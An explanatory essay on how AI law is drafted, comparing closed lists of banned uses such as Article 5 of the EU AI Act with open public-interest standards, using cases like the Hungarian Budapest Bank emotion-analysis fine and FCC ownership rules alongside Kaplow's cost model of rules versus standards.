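# Lists of Banned Uses and Public-Interest Standards in AI Law

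## Two ways to write an AI prohibition

A legislature that wants to stop a harmful use of artificial intelligence can name the use and ban it, or it can give a regulator a general instruction, often to act in the public interest, and let the regulator decide which uses to stop. Legal scholars call this choice "rules versus standards" and were debating it long before AI regulation. The European Union took the first approach in the AI Act, its general law on AI from 2024, which includes a short list of prohibited practices. The United States has taken the second approach to broadcasting since at least 1934. Lawmakers now face this choice often. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the year before, and that almost 150 became law.

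### Emotion recognition, handled both ways

Software that guesses how people feel from their voices makes a good test case, because European authorities have dealt with it by both routes.

Budapest Bank in Hungary recorded its customer service calls. Every night an AI program picked out keywords from the new recordings, guessed each caller's emotional state and ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied. Staff then chose whom to call back. The bank did not tell customers about this or give them a way to object, according to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary by Hungary's data protection authority on the European Data Protection Board's website. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), adds that the bank also analysed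 its employees' voices to measure their performance. The bank's reason for not telling customers was that an explanation would make the start of each call too long.

In February 2022 the authority ordered the bank to stop processing customers' emotions and fined it about €650,000. The authority had no ban on emotion recognition to apply, so it used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on its own "legitimate interests" to process personal data must weigh those interests against the rights of the people concerned. The authority found that the bank had not done this properly and that the technology worked too poorly to justify the intrusion. It also wanted a separate weighing for employees because of their subordinate position, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

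A specific statutory ban has covered part of this case since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bans AI systems that infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, an overview of the bans by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition. A bank can therefore quickly find out that it may not do this to its staff.

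The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the ban does not cover emotion recognition aimed at customers. The Act treats these systems as "high-risk", which means companies may use them if they meet a set of requirements. The rules for high-risk systems include something much closer to a public-interest clause. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, if a national authority finds that a high-risk system fully complies with the Act but still poses a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection", it must require the operator to remove the risk. The clause can apply to risks that nobody foresaw, but readers cannot tell from it whether ranking angry bank customers is allowed.

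So the list gives an earlier and clearer answer, but only about the staff. The Hungarian investigation covered the bank's practice from May 2018 to September 2021, and the bank got its ruling only afterward, but that ruling dealt with both customers and employees.

### The terms

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as an example of a *rule*. A driver doing 66 has broken the law, whatever the circumstances. A *standard* would be an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed, which leaves somebody to weigh the weather, the traffic and the state of the brakes. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or regulator decides what a standard requires when applying it to something a person has already done.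 Kaplow's distinction matters more for AI, because lawmakers who write a rule have to know in advance what it should prohibit.

A *closed list* is a statute's list of banned uses, which covers nothing else until the legislature adds to it. An *open standard* is a general test, such as "unfair", that a regulator applies to conduct the statute does not name. A *public-interest standard* is an open standard that tests whether the public interest requires something. The GDPR's weighing of interests is an open standard but not a public-interest standard. This matters when people cite the Budapest Bank case for or against broad regulatory power, because the authority was applying a law built around privacy questions. In *delegation*, the legislature gives a regulator the power to make binding decisions within stated limits.

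A *residual clause* is a general clause that sits beside a list to catch what the list misses. Article 5 has no residual clause, such as a ban on "any other AI practice that causes comparable harm", so its list is closed. The law around the list may still be quite open, because Article 5 leaves in place any prohibitions that follow from other EU law. The Hungarian authority, for example, could bring its case against the bank again on the same grounds.

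### Precision, closure and who decides

Advocates tend to treat these choices as a package. The AI Now Institute, in *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale*, argues for flat bans because they make plain that the public decides whether and how anyone uses AI. Its proposed list starts with a ban on all emotion detection and also covers predictive policing, health insurance denials and military applications. This approach is appealing because it offers clear words, a definite list, and control by elected officials. Opponents have their own package, in which expert regulators apply flexible tests to new facts. But a legislature makes at least three separate decisions here, and it can combine them in other ways.

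A closed list can be full of vague words. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans manipulative AI, but only where the technique distorts behaviour "materially", by "appreciably impairing" a person's ability to make an informed decision, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". Each of those is a question of degree that somebody has to answer after the event. The ban on social scoring likewise depends in part on whether the resulting treatment is "unjustified or disproportionate". By contrast, the ban on building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV is fairly close to a precise rule. Article 5's list is closed, but some of its items are standards, so the Bundesnetzagentur tells companies that applying it takes a case-by-case assessment.

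A short prohibition can also be imprecise. One item on the AI Now list would ban the use of surveillance data to set prices or wages, but the legislature would leave someone else to decide whether a supermarket's loyalty-card records count as surveillance data. For this reason, Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates the question of how finely a law distinguishes kinds of behaviour from the question of when the law acquires that level of detail.

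A regulator with very broad power can still write precise, even rigid, rules. The US Communications Act lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulate broadcasters "as public convenience, interest, or necessity requires". In 1975 the FCC used that standard to forbid any one owner to hold both a broadcast station and a daily print newspaper in the same market. Once the FCC had defined a market, an owner could check compliance by counting its stations and newspapers there. The agency had turned Congress's standard into a rule well before any particular merger came along.

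The legislature wrote the emotion ban, but regulators have since been deciding what it covers. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, meaning data drawn from a person's body or behaviour, such as a face or a voice. The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions nevertheless limit the ban to inferences from biometric data and exclude inferring emotions from written text, as the Future of Privacy Forum reports. A manager who runs staff emails through a program that scores morale would seem to be covered by the article's wording but exempt under the guidelines. The guidelines also widen the ban by extending "workplace" to cover job applicants.

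A closed list stops regulators from adding prohibitions but leaves them a good deal of say over how broadly each one applies. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) responded to a notice of 31 October 2024, in which the Dutch data protection authority asked for input on its reading of the ban. The authority takes the ban to cover intentions as well as emotions, so software that predicts from someone's face that they are about to resign would be unlawful. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the text leaves this unclear.

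An open standard also doesn't require a regulator. A legislature can ban "unreasonably dangerous" uses and let courts decide in lawsuits which uses qualify. Most current proposals for AI do involve a regulator, however, so it helps to know what regulators do.

### What regulators do, and what courts do about it

A regulator can make general rules or decide single cases. To make a rule in the United States, it normally publishes a proposal, invites comments and then issues a final rule with its reasons, which binds everyone in the field from then on. The newspaper rule worked this way. In a single case, such as the Hungarian one, the regulator issues an order and perhaps a fine for one company. Everyone else has to guess how far the reasoning extends, and it can extend surprisingly far. Bank employees made the final choice about which customers to call back, but the Hungarian authority held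 that the process counted as automated decision-making because the software had influenced the choice. Lewis Silkin found that questionable, since the relevant GDPR article refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Other companies that use AI but leave the final decision to a person learned of this interpretation only when the authority fined the bank.

Guidance is the easiest tool to issue and the least binding. An authority uses it to explain to companies how it understands the law, without changing it. The Commission issued its guidelines on the AI Act's prohibitions on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions began to apply, but they became available in all the EU's official languages only in late July. They are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what Article 5 means. They still matter a lot in practice, and the Bundesnetzagentur,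 for example, bases its own overview of the bans on them.

Courts that review a regulator's decision ask, roughly, whether the legislature gave it the power it used and whether it used that power sensibly. American courts have disagreed sharply over the first question in recent years. On the second, the U.S. Supreme Court stated clearly in *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Prometheus Radio Project et al* (2021) that agency action must be "reasonable and reasonably explained", and that a court may not substitute its own policy judgment for the agency's.

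That case shows how much room this leaves. In 2016 the FCC reviewed its ownership rules and decided that the public interest required keeping them with minor changes. In 2017, under a new chair, it decided that cable and the internet had made some of them obsolete, repealed the newspaper rule and one other, and loosened a third. Advocacy groups sued, and a federal appeals court threw out the changes because the FCC had too little evidence about their effect on minority and female ownership of stations. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It noted that the FCC had asked for better data more than once and received none that pointed to harm, and that the law does not require agencies to commission their own studies. The justices had to decide only whether the FCC had considered the matter and given reasons that made sense, not whether dropping the rules was good for the public.

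One can read this as a warning about open standards, since the same two words, "public interest", supported opposite conclusions a year apart. But review by courts can also make an agency's rules very hard to change, whatever the agency currently believes. The same appeals court had been blocking the FCC's attempts to change these rules for 17 years, so in 2021 they were much the same as in 2002.

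Judges have a different job when the law lists banned uses. In an Article 5 case, the court must decide what the words mean, and how well the regulator reasoned is secondary.

### The question and three tests

A legislature that wants to stop harmful uses of AI without stopping much else should choose a design, or a mixture, based on how costly and accurate each is, how it fares in court, and how it handles situations nobody expected.

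Kaplow finds that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for people to follow and for adjudicators to apply. How accurately a prohibition targets harm matters as much as these costs. A rule is *over-inclusive* when it forbids harmless conduct, as a ban on all emotion detection would if it covered the therapeutic tools that the EU exempts. A rule is *under-inclusive* when it fails to forbid harmful conduct, as Article 5(1)(f) does if the Budapest Bank's customers deserved its protection.

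A cruder way to judge a ban is whether it survives in court. A ban protects nobody if judges strike it down, or while they keep it on hold for fifteen years.

The EU has already had to reopen its list once to cover uses it had not foreseen. On 8 July 2026 it adopted a regulation that bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) states that these bans apply from 2 December 2026, 22 months after the original prohibitions took effect.

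## The cost of rules and the cost of standards

Working out which uses of AI are harmful costs money, whoever does it. Kaplow bases the economic case for and against rules on this cost. A legislature that writes a rule does the work once, when it hears experts, looks at products, argues about exceptions and settles on wording. Under a standard, each company that wants to analyse its employees' voices pays a lawyer to predict what a regulator would decide. If there is a dispute, the regulator repeats the analysis, and a court may then do so too.

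Whether a rule or a standard costs less overall depends mainly on how often the conduct occurs. When thousands of people do much the same thing every year, a rule is better because it saves each of them from commissioning the same analysis. When the conduct is rare, or every instance is different, a standard is better because the legislature would otherwise pay to answer questions that nobody will ask. Conduct counts even if it never leads to a lawsuit. If a thousand employers read the AI Act and decide against buying emotion recognition software, the ban has saved the cost of a thousand legal opinions.

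Kaplow then looks at how people behave when legal advice costs money. Under a rule, a small company can usually find out where it stands by reading the text. Under a standard, proper advice may cost more than the project is worth, so the company guesses. Some companies take too much risk, and others drop a harmless product. A slightly inaccurate rule can therefore produce better behaviour than a standard, even if a wise judge would apply the standard perfectly three years later.

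Kaplow also argues that over- and under-inclusion come mostly from a law's simplicity, and that both rules and standards can be simple or complex. A legislature can write a rule with forty exceptions, and a judge can apply a standard by looking at a single fact. People who complain that rules are crude tend to compare a simple rule with a complicated standard.

Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner had already described much of this trade-off in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), which asked how precise the law should be. Two of the costs they counted matter here. Settling details in a legislature takes a lot of effort because so many people have to agree, and detailed laws go out of date faster than general ones. The AI Act's list of prohibited practices had to satisfy the European Parliament and a majority of the EU's 27 governments, which made its wording hard to settle.

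### When a rule pays for itself

The basic argument fits on one line. A legislature should prefer the rule if

n × L × s > D

Here D is the extra cost of drafting a rule instead of a standard, s is what the rule saves each time somebody has to work out the law, n is the number of such cases a year, and L is the number of years the rule stays accurate.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rule costs an extra €8 million to draft and saves €20,000 a case. It then pays for itself after 400 cases. At 100 cases a year, it has to stay accurate for four years to do so.

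Rules usually become outdated gradually, as products change and the wording fits them a little less well each year. Suppose the saving per case starts at €20,000 and falls steadily by €8,000 a year, because more and more companies need a lawyer to tell them whether the old wording covers the new product. The saving reaches zero after two and a half years and averages €10,000 over that time, so 250 cases save €2.5 million, less than a third of the drafting cost. The rule would need 320 cases a year to break even.

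| Saving lost each year | Saving reaches zero after | Total gain at 100 cases a year | Cases a year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | 5 years | €5 million | 160 |
| €8,000 | 2.5 years | €2.5 million | 320 |
| €16,000 | 1.25 years | €1.25 million | 640 |

A rule that ages twice as fast needs twice as many cases to be worth writing. The outcome also depends on whether the legislature repeals the rule once the saving runs out. If the rule stays in force and the decline continues, each case costs more than it would have under a standard, and after five years these losses cancel the entire gain. A legislature that writes rules for a fast-moving field therefore needs to be good at repealing them.

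The sum leaves out the harm avoided when a ban stops a damaging practice three years earlier. A legislature could reasonably add the value of avoiding that harm to s, and could also subtract the value of the harmless products the ban blocks. Both values are hard to estimate, and nobody appears to have measured even the legal costs of an AI prohibition, so the formula is more useful for seeing which facts matter than for producing an answer.

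### Vehicles in the park

The formula assumes that a rule is cheap to apply once it exists. Legal philosophers were arguing about this long before the economists arrived.

In 1958 the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases around it. An official can simply apply the rule to cases in the core, but has to decide what the rule ought to cover in the penumbra, which is much like applying a standard.

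Lon Fuller of Harvard replied in the same year that even the core is less settled than Hart supposed. In Fuller's first example, some local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but nobody can say whether the rule forbids this one without asking what the rule is for. In his second example, it is an offence to sleep in a railway station. A passenger whose train is late nods off upright on a bench at three in the morning, while another man has settled down on a bench with a pillow and a blanket but has not managed to fall asleep. Read literally, the rule applies only to the passenger, though anyone who knows why a town would pass such a rule would rather apply it to the man with the blanket.

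The EU's emotion recognition ban raises the same problem as the memorial truck. A supermarket camera that reads shoppers' moods could fall under the ban's literal words, because it infers emotions in a workplace. Regulators, however, read the ban as protecting only employees. That reading is sensible, but it can't be derived from the text alone, so the supermarket still needs a lawyer. In the formula, the saving in every such case is close to zero.

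Cass Sunstein, in *Problems with Rules* (1995), adds that rules invite evasion, since people can look for a version of the forbidden act that the wording doesn't cover. Software makes this easy. A vendor that may not sell employers a tool for detecting frustration could sell one that detects fatigue, which the AI Act's recitals class as a physical state and not an emotion, and the two tools might run on nearly the same code. Sunstein also warns that rules can lead officials to use discretion out of public view. When a rule gives a silly result, they often quietly decline to enforce it without giving reasons, whereas a standard would at least make the regulator explain its decision.

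Pierre Schlag raised a more general doubt in *Rules and Standards* (1985). He observed that the two camps make the same stock arguments in every field of law, and that each argument has a ready reply. For example, one side argues that rules deter because people know where the line is, and the other replies that this lets people go right up to it. He also noted that a legal command has two parts, a trigger and a response, and that either can be hard or soft. A $10 fine for any noise above 70 decibels is hard in both parts, while a law that lets a court forbid "excessive" noise where it would do irreparable harm is soft in both. Lawmakers can combine a hard part with a soft one, so a law often can't be classed simply as a rule or a standard.

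Schlag is probably right that reciting the virtues of certainty and flexibility cannot settle the choice between rules and standards. This is a reason to prefer Kaplow's approach over the older debate, because how often conduct recurs and how quickly wording becomes outdated are empirical questions whose answers differ between AI uses.

### How well AI fits the model

Some AI uses recur in nearly identical form. A company that sells call-centre software sells the same product to hundreds of employers, who all face the same legal question, so a ban on that product would quickly apply to many cases. By contrast, a manipulative AI system can adjust its approach to each person, so two of its victims may have seen nothing in common. A precise rule against manipulative techniques would apply to few cases per technique, however many victims there were in total. It therefore makes sense that the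 AI Act's drafters used less precise words like "materially" and "significant".

How quickly a rule's wording becomes outdated depends on what it describes. Rules about effects on people, such as a ban on intimate images made without consent, should last well. Rules about technical features, such as a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, become outdated as the technology changes. Amending the rule helps but costs money. Suppose that, in the illustration above, the rule is amended every two and a half years, and each amendment costs €1 million and restores the full saving. At 100 cases a year, the rule would take four amendments and more than eleven years to recover its costs.

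A legislature also cannot count on regulators to update rules cheaply. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) draws on the literature about "ossification", the tendency of US rulemaking to collect so many procedural requirements that agencies avoid it. They turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are quicker but less open to the public, and leave their old rules in place, which is the expensive option in the illustration.

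Under a standard, companies and the public bear the uncertainty unequally. Dickinson notes that corporate compliance officers tend to recommend more caution than the law requires, because they personally suffer if something goes wrong, and this holds back innovation. A company that expects no investigation has the opposite incentive, which leaves the risk with the people affected, as it did with Budapest Bank's customers for over three years. Companies also know their own costs much better than any regulator does, and a standard that weighs costs against benefits gives them a reason to exaggerate. Kaplow's model leaves this out. But a precise rule doesn't remove the companies' information advantage, since the same companies will be involved when the legislature drafts it. Dickinson expects the largest technology firms to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

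Precedent could remove much of the savings from writing a rule in advance. Kaplow allows that the first decision under a standard may settle its meaning for later cases, turning the standard into a rule without anyone drafting one. If a court did this after 50 cases in the illustration, a rule written in advance would have saved only 50 × €20,000, or €1 million, and would never recover its €8 million. The rule costs more than the standard whenever a court sets the precedent before the 400th case.

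The US Supreme Court, however, sometimes stops lower courts from turning its standards into rules, a practice Coenen (2014) studied in *Rules Against Rulification*. For example, Florida's highest court had required a set of records, including the dog's performance in the field, before a police dog's alert could justify a search. In 2013 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this checklist and told judges to look at all the circumstances. Coenen thinks the Court should block such rules sparingly, because doing so keeps lower courts from helping to develop the law and deprives the Court of their experience.

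For AI, the bigger obstacle is a shortage of decisions. Precedent comes from disputes that reach a decision, and companies often settle or change their products first. A decision may also come after the system it concerns is no longer sold. And an order from one country's regulator doesn't bind regulators elsewhere. Banks in Portugal could learn something about the law from the Hungarian decision on emotion recognition, but they would still need a lawyer.

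### Statutes that name the technology

Statutes that describe a technology instead of a harm are among those that age worst. Dickinson argues that legislatures should rarely respond to new technology with new statutes, because general law on fraud, injury and contract already covers most of what people fear. Dickinson's cautionary example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 against "the technologically sophisticated criminal who breaks into computerized data files". The Act prohibited unauthorized access to government systems. In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer", which came to mean almost anything with an internet connection. Prosecutors and private litigants then used it against conduct that had little to do with hacking. Courts have only recently narrowed its reach. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who took money to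 look up a licence plate had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database.

This episode shows bad drafting, but it doesn't quite prove Dickinson's point. The trouble came from the phrase "authorized" access, which is vague and not very technological, in a criminal statute whose scope Congress kept widening. A narrow rule against breaking into government computers would have become irrelevant over time. The Act worked more like an open standard backed by prison sentences. The episode counts against broad new AI offences at least as much as against specific ones.

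The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, also from 1986, is the better example of a law that has aged. It governs when American police can get data from companies such as Google and OpenAI. According to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), its drafters wanted it to accommodate new technology, but parts of it are decades out of date. Some of the gaps reflect how communications were categorized in 1986. A reform proposal on Lawfare would give electronic messages the safeguards that wiretap law already gives phone calls and spoken conversations, such as limits on which crimes justify interception and the right to keep unlawfully obtained evidence out of court. The proposal's sponsors want a more technology-neutral law that treats communications alike whatever carries them.

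Paul Ohm, a law professor, took the other side in *The Argument Against Technology Neutral Surveillance Laws*, an essay in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). Ohm sees some benefit in wording that goes out of date, because it works like an expiry date. When people move on from the technology a statute names, the statute no longer fits, and Congress has to examine and debate the new technology. A neutral statute continues to apply, so it determines how much power the police have over tools that no legislator had in mind, without a vote.

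The argument is attractive to anyone who distrusts delegation, but it depends on the legislature returning to the law. The EU did so fairly quickly with its AI list, while Congress has still not dealt with email after four decades. Expiry dates also suit grants of government power, Ohm's subject, much better than prohibitions on business, which most AI bans are. When a ban on a commercial practice becomes outdated, companies may do whatever its wording misses, and by the time the legislature takes an interest, an industry depends on those omissions.

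Deceptive design in websites and apps can push people into purchases they don't want, for example by hiding the cancel button or by using personal data to find the customers most likely to fall for an offer. US law already covers this through an open standard, older than the computer, that lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, act against unfair or deceptive practices. Reported online fraud nevertheless rose from 181,297 cases in 2019 to 358,882 in 2023, and legislators responded with proposals to restrict the technologies involved.

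Dickinson (2024), in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, thinks this is a mistake. Online fraud is still fraud, and the old standard fits it comfortably. What has changed is the cost of committing it, since software can now find and target one more victim for almost nothing. Meanwhile the FTC can pursue only a few dozen of the hundreds of thousands of reports a year. Restricting data analysis or personalised marketing would burden every honest seller, and the fraudsters would switch tools or ignore the law. Dickinson would rather have the victims sue under state consumer laws, and concentrate the FTC on the four kinds of scheme that private lawsuits can't easily reach:

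- operators who move quickly or work from abroad
- schemes that take too little from each person for anyone to bother suing
- sites whose interface changes so often that victims can't show they all saw the same thing, which makes a joint lawsuit difficult
- companies whose terms force customers into individual arbitration

In Kaplow's terms, the claim is that a new rule would save very little per case, because everyone already knows from a long line of decisions that lying to customers is illegal. This is convincing for outright fraud, since a man who sells fake investments knows he is breaking the law.

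This argument is less convincing for large, legitimate companies whose subscriptions are easy to start and tedious to end. They aren't going to ignore a rule, and many of them are unsure, or can plausibly claim to be unsure, when an annoying interface becomes deceptive. A rule that cancelling must take no more steps than signing up would remove that uncertainty. It would also be cheaper to enforce, because the agency could count clicks instead of proving that the design misled people, and that matters if the FTC can afford only a few dozen cases. Dickinson's main objection wouldn't apply, because the rule would regulate the cancel button and not data analysis.

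### Letting machines write the rules

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) claim that technology will make it unnecessary to choose between the two. The legislature would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called "micro-directives", one for every situation. Instead of a fixed speed limit or an order to drive reasonably, a driver would see a speed on the dashboard adjusted for the rain, the traffic and the state of the brakes. The command would be as clear as a rule and would suit the circumstances as well as a standard. In the formula, D would shrink because nobody would have to draft the catalogue by hand, and s would shrink because nobody would need a lawyer.

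When Casey and Niblett first circulated "The Death of Rules and Standards" in 2015, the implausible part was having a machine translate a legislature's goal into specific commands. Language models have made that much more plausible, but the machine still needs a definite goal. It can work on reducing road deaths without slowing traffic too much, once somebody has decided how many minutes of delay a life is worth, but "the public interest" is too vague. Legislators often choose a vague standard because they couldn't agree on anything more definite, so a machine that needs a definite goal would make them return to that disagreement.

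Prediction also relies on past decisions or measured outcomes, and a new use of AI has neither, so the machine would be least reliable in the cases for which legislatures want open standards. It would also be easier to evade. Someone who evades a rule in Sunstein's account has to read it and hire a clever adviser, whereas a company with access to the catalogue could query it a million times to find the most harmful thing it still permits. Ordinary people would be worse off in one respect, because nobody can read a law with a billion entries, let alone campaign against it.

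John McGinnis argues in Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* that cheap computation should lead legislatures to keep the distinction between rules and standards and use more standards. Standards and judge-made law adapt to new facts, but people find it hard to know how they will apply. Better legal search and prediction reduce that difficulty.

Under the formula, McGinnis seems to have the stronger argument. If software cuts the saving per case from €20,000 to €5,000, the rule in the illustration needs 1,600 cases instead of 400 to break even. The number returns to 400 only if the extra drafting cost also falls by three quarters, from €8 million to €2 million. Software can make legal research and drafting cheaper. But as Ehrlich and Posner recognized, much of a legislature's spending on a detailed rule goes toward getting many people to agree to it, and that cost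 is likely to fall more slowly than the price of legal advice.

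## Closed lists of banned uses

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known closed list of banned AI uses, and most of its items are narrower than their common names suggest. For example, the item often called the ban on predictive policing does not prohibit police from using AI to predict which streets will have burglaries.

### The original eight bans

The list had eight items when it took effect on 2 February 2025. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the wording of two later additions, which cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

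| Article 5(1) | What it bans | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | AI that manipulates or deceives people into decisions they would not otherwise take | The distortion must be material, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely |
| (b) | AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation | The same thresholds |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to worse treatment | The data must come from an unrelated context, or the treatment must be unjustified or disproportionate |
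| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction must rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Voice recordings fall outside, as do collections of faces that nobody uses to recognise people |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses fall outside |
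| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Other traits fall outside, as does labelling lawfully acquired datasets |
| (h) | Live remote biometric identification by police in public places | Police may still search for specific victims, threats and suspects, normally with prior authorisation |

Points (a) to (g) ban both selling and using the systems they describe. Point (h) bans only use, so a company may sell live facial recognition systems that the police are rarely allowed to use.

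A ban applies only if a system meets every condition in an item. Most systems that avoid a ban because they don't meet one condition fall into the Act's high-risk category. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) covers all these conditions in about 135 pages.

### Inferring emotions at work and in schools

The emotion ban was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). The EU's data protection bodies responded to that proposal by calling for a ban on nearly all AI that infers emotions, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts. Lawmakers adopted a much narrower ban that applies only in workplaces and education, where employers and teachers have power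 over the people they would be monitoring.

The ban applies only if somebody sells, puts into service or uses a system that infers emotions in a workplace or an education institution, and there is no medical or safety reason for it.

The European Commission reads "emotions" broadly, so a vendor cannot escape the ban by claiming that its software detects an angry "attitude" instead of anger. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. Software may also detect an expression if it doesn't infer an emotion from it, so a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile but may not use software to infer that they are happy. The Future of Privacy Forum expects these distinctions to be hard to apply, because pain and tiredness can look like emotions on a face, and it isn't clear whether a mood counts as an emotion.

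Many of the Commission's examples form pairs in which a small change moves a system across the line:

| Unlawful | Outside the ban |
|---|---|
| Inferring an employee's emotions from typing rhythm | Inferring them from what the employee wrote |
| Supermarket cameras that track whether staff are happy | Supermarket cameras that look for customers about to commit a robbery, if they track no staff |
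| A language app that reads emotions, when a school requires it | The same app when someone uses it independently |
| Exam software that detects anxiety | Exam software that tracks where students look |
| Measuring employees' stress in general | Measuring it where a lapse would be dangerous, as with hazardous chemicals |
| Tracking call-centre employees' emotions | Doing so only to train them, if the results never affect their jobs |

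The text of the Act supports some of these lines better than others. It has no exemption for staff training, but the European Commission lets a call centre analyse its employees' emotions for their own training, provided that the personnel department never sees the results. The Commission also exempts cameras that detect aggressive faces at a football stadium and unavoidably scan the security guards' faces too, because the guards aren't the target. Both exemptions seem sensible, but they aren't in the statute and don't bind a court.

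The European Commission reads the statute's exception narrowly, limiting therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and safety uses to protecting life and health. An employer therefore can't justify emotion tracking as a way to prevent theft, and software that looks for signs of burnout or depression in staff remains illegal even if the employer means well.

The ban is harder to apply to systems that infer emotions as a secondary function. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, considers it unclear whether the ban covers a meeting transcription tool that can also detect emotions. The European Commission accepts that providers of general-purpose systems may not know where customers use them. It expects providers to rule out the banned use in their terms, include the relevant information in their instructions, and act if they learn of misuse. This leaves much of the responsibility with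 employers. If ordinary voice assistants can all infer emotions, the authorities will have to monitor far more employers than there would have been vendors of specialised software.

### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence. Profiling, as in the GDPR, means automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life. The Act's preamble gives nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of traits. The ban reflects the idea that the authorities should judge people on what they have done.

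The European Commission reads the wording of this ban as excluding many systems. Companies are not natural persons, so a customs authority may score them for fraud, although a sole trader is a borderline case. Minor traffic offences usually aren't criminal, and whether other offences are criminal may depend on national law, subject to review by the Court of Justice. Predictions about places also fall outside the ban because they don't concern a particular person. But if the police add a neighbourhood's score to a resident's profile, the system is in principle making a prediction about a person.

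The word "solely" causes most of the difficulty. The European Commission accepts that other information can take a system outside the ban, but only if that information is "real, substantial and meaningful". The crime-prediction post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series concludes that vendors and police forces will have to document their reasoning to show that the information meets this standard.

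The Commission's examples of a banned and a permitted system both use age and other personal details. A police system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status would be unlawful. A judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial may use a tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, along with their age group, social behaviour, income and employment status.

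The two systems use similar personal details. The European Commission considers the judge's tool lawful because it supports a human assessment already based on objective facts. Article 5(1)(d) contains an exception of this kind, but it covers assessments of a person's "involvement" in a criminal activity. The facts before the judge concern the alleged crime, while the tool predicts future offending. The Commission also argues that a system can fall outside the ban without meeting the exception, so the judge's tool might still be lawful, but a court could reasonably read the text more strictly.

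The ban mostly does not affect private companies. It does not cover a bank that profiles customers to protect its own money. It can apply to a bank that has a legal duty to look for money launderers, but the European Commission considers that the ban does not cover a bank that complies with the anti-money-laundering rules.

A Dutch case shows that point (d) may cover little of the problem. The country's probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate offenders' risk of committing further crimes. The European Commission cited it in the guidelines as an example of the opportunities crime prediction offers. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation has since found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and could discriminate. The justice ministry told the service to adjust OxRec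 or stop using it. Point (d) would probably not have banned OxRec, because a convicted offender's record supplies the kind of objective facts that take a system outside the ban.

The AI Act also doesn't apply to systems used only for national security, so an intelligence service could lawfully use a prediction tool that the police may not. The Future of Privacy Forum criticises the Commission's discussion of this ban for not explaining where police work ends and national security begins.

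### Fines and the enforcement record

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For small businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The GDPR's maximum is €20 million or 4%.

The European Commission notes that each member state decides whether and to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies. Points (d) and (h) are mainly about the police, so in a country that exempts public bodies from fines, an authority could order a police force to stop breaking the law but couldn't fine it.

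No authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5 by early December 2026. This is not surprising, because the rules on enforcing the bans began to apply only on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans themselves, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). In the meantime, an employee could in principle have gone to a national court, because EU regulations apply directly.

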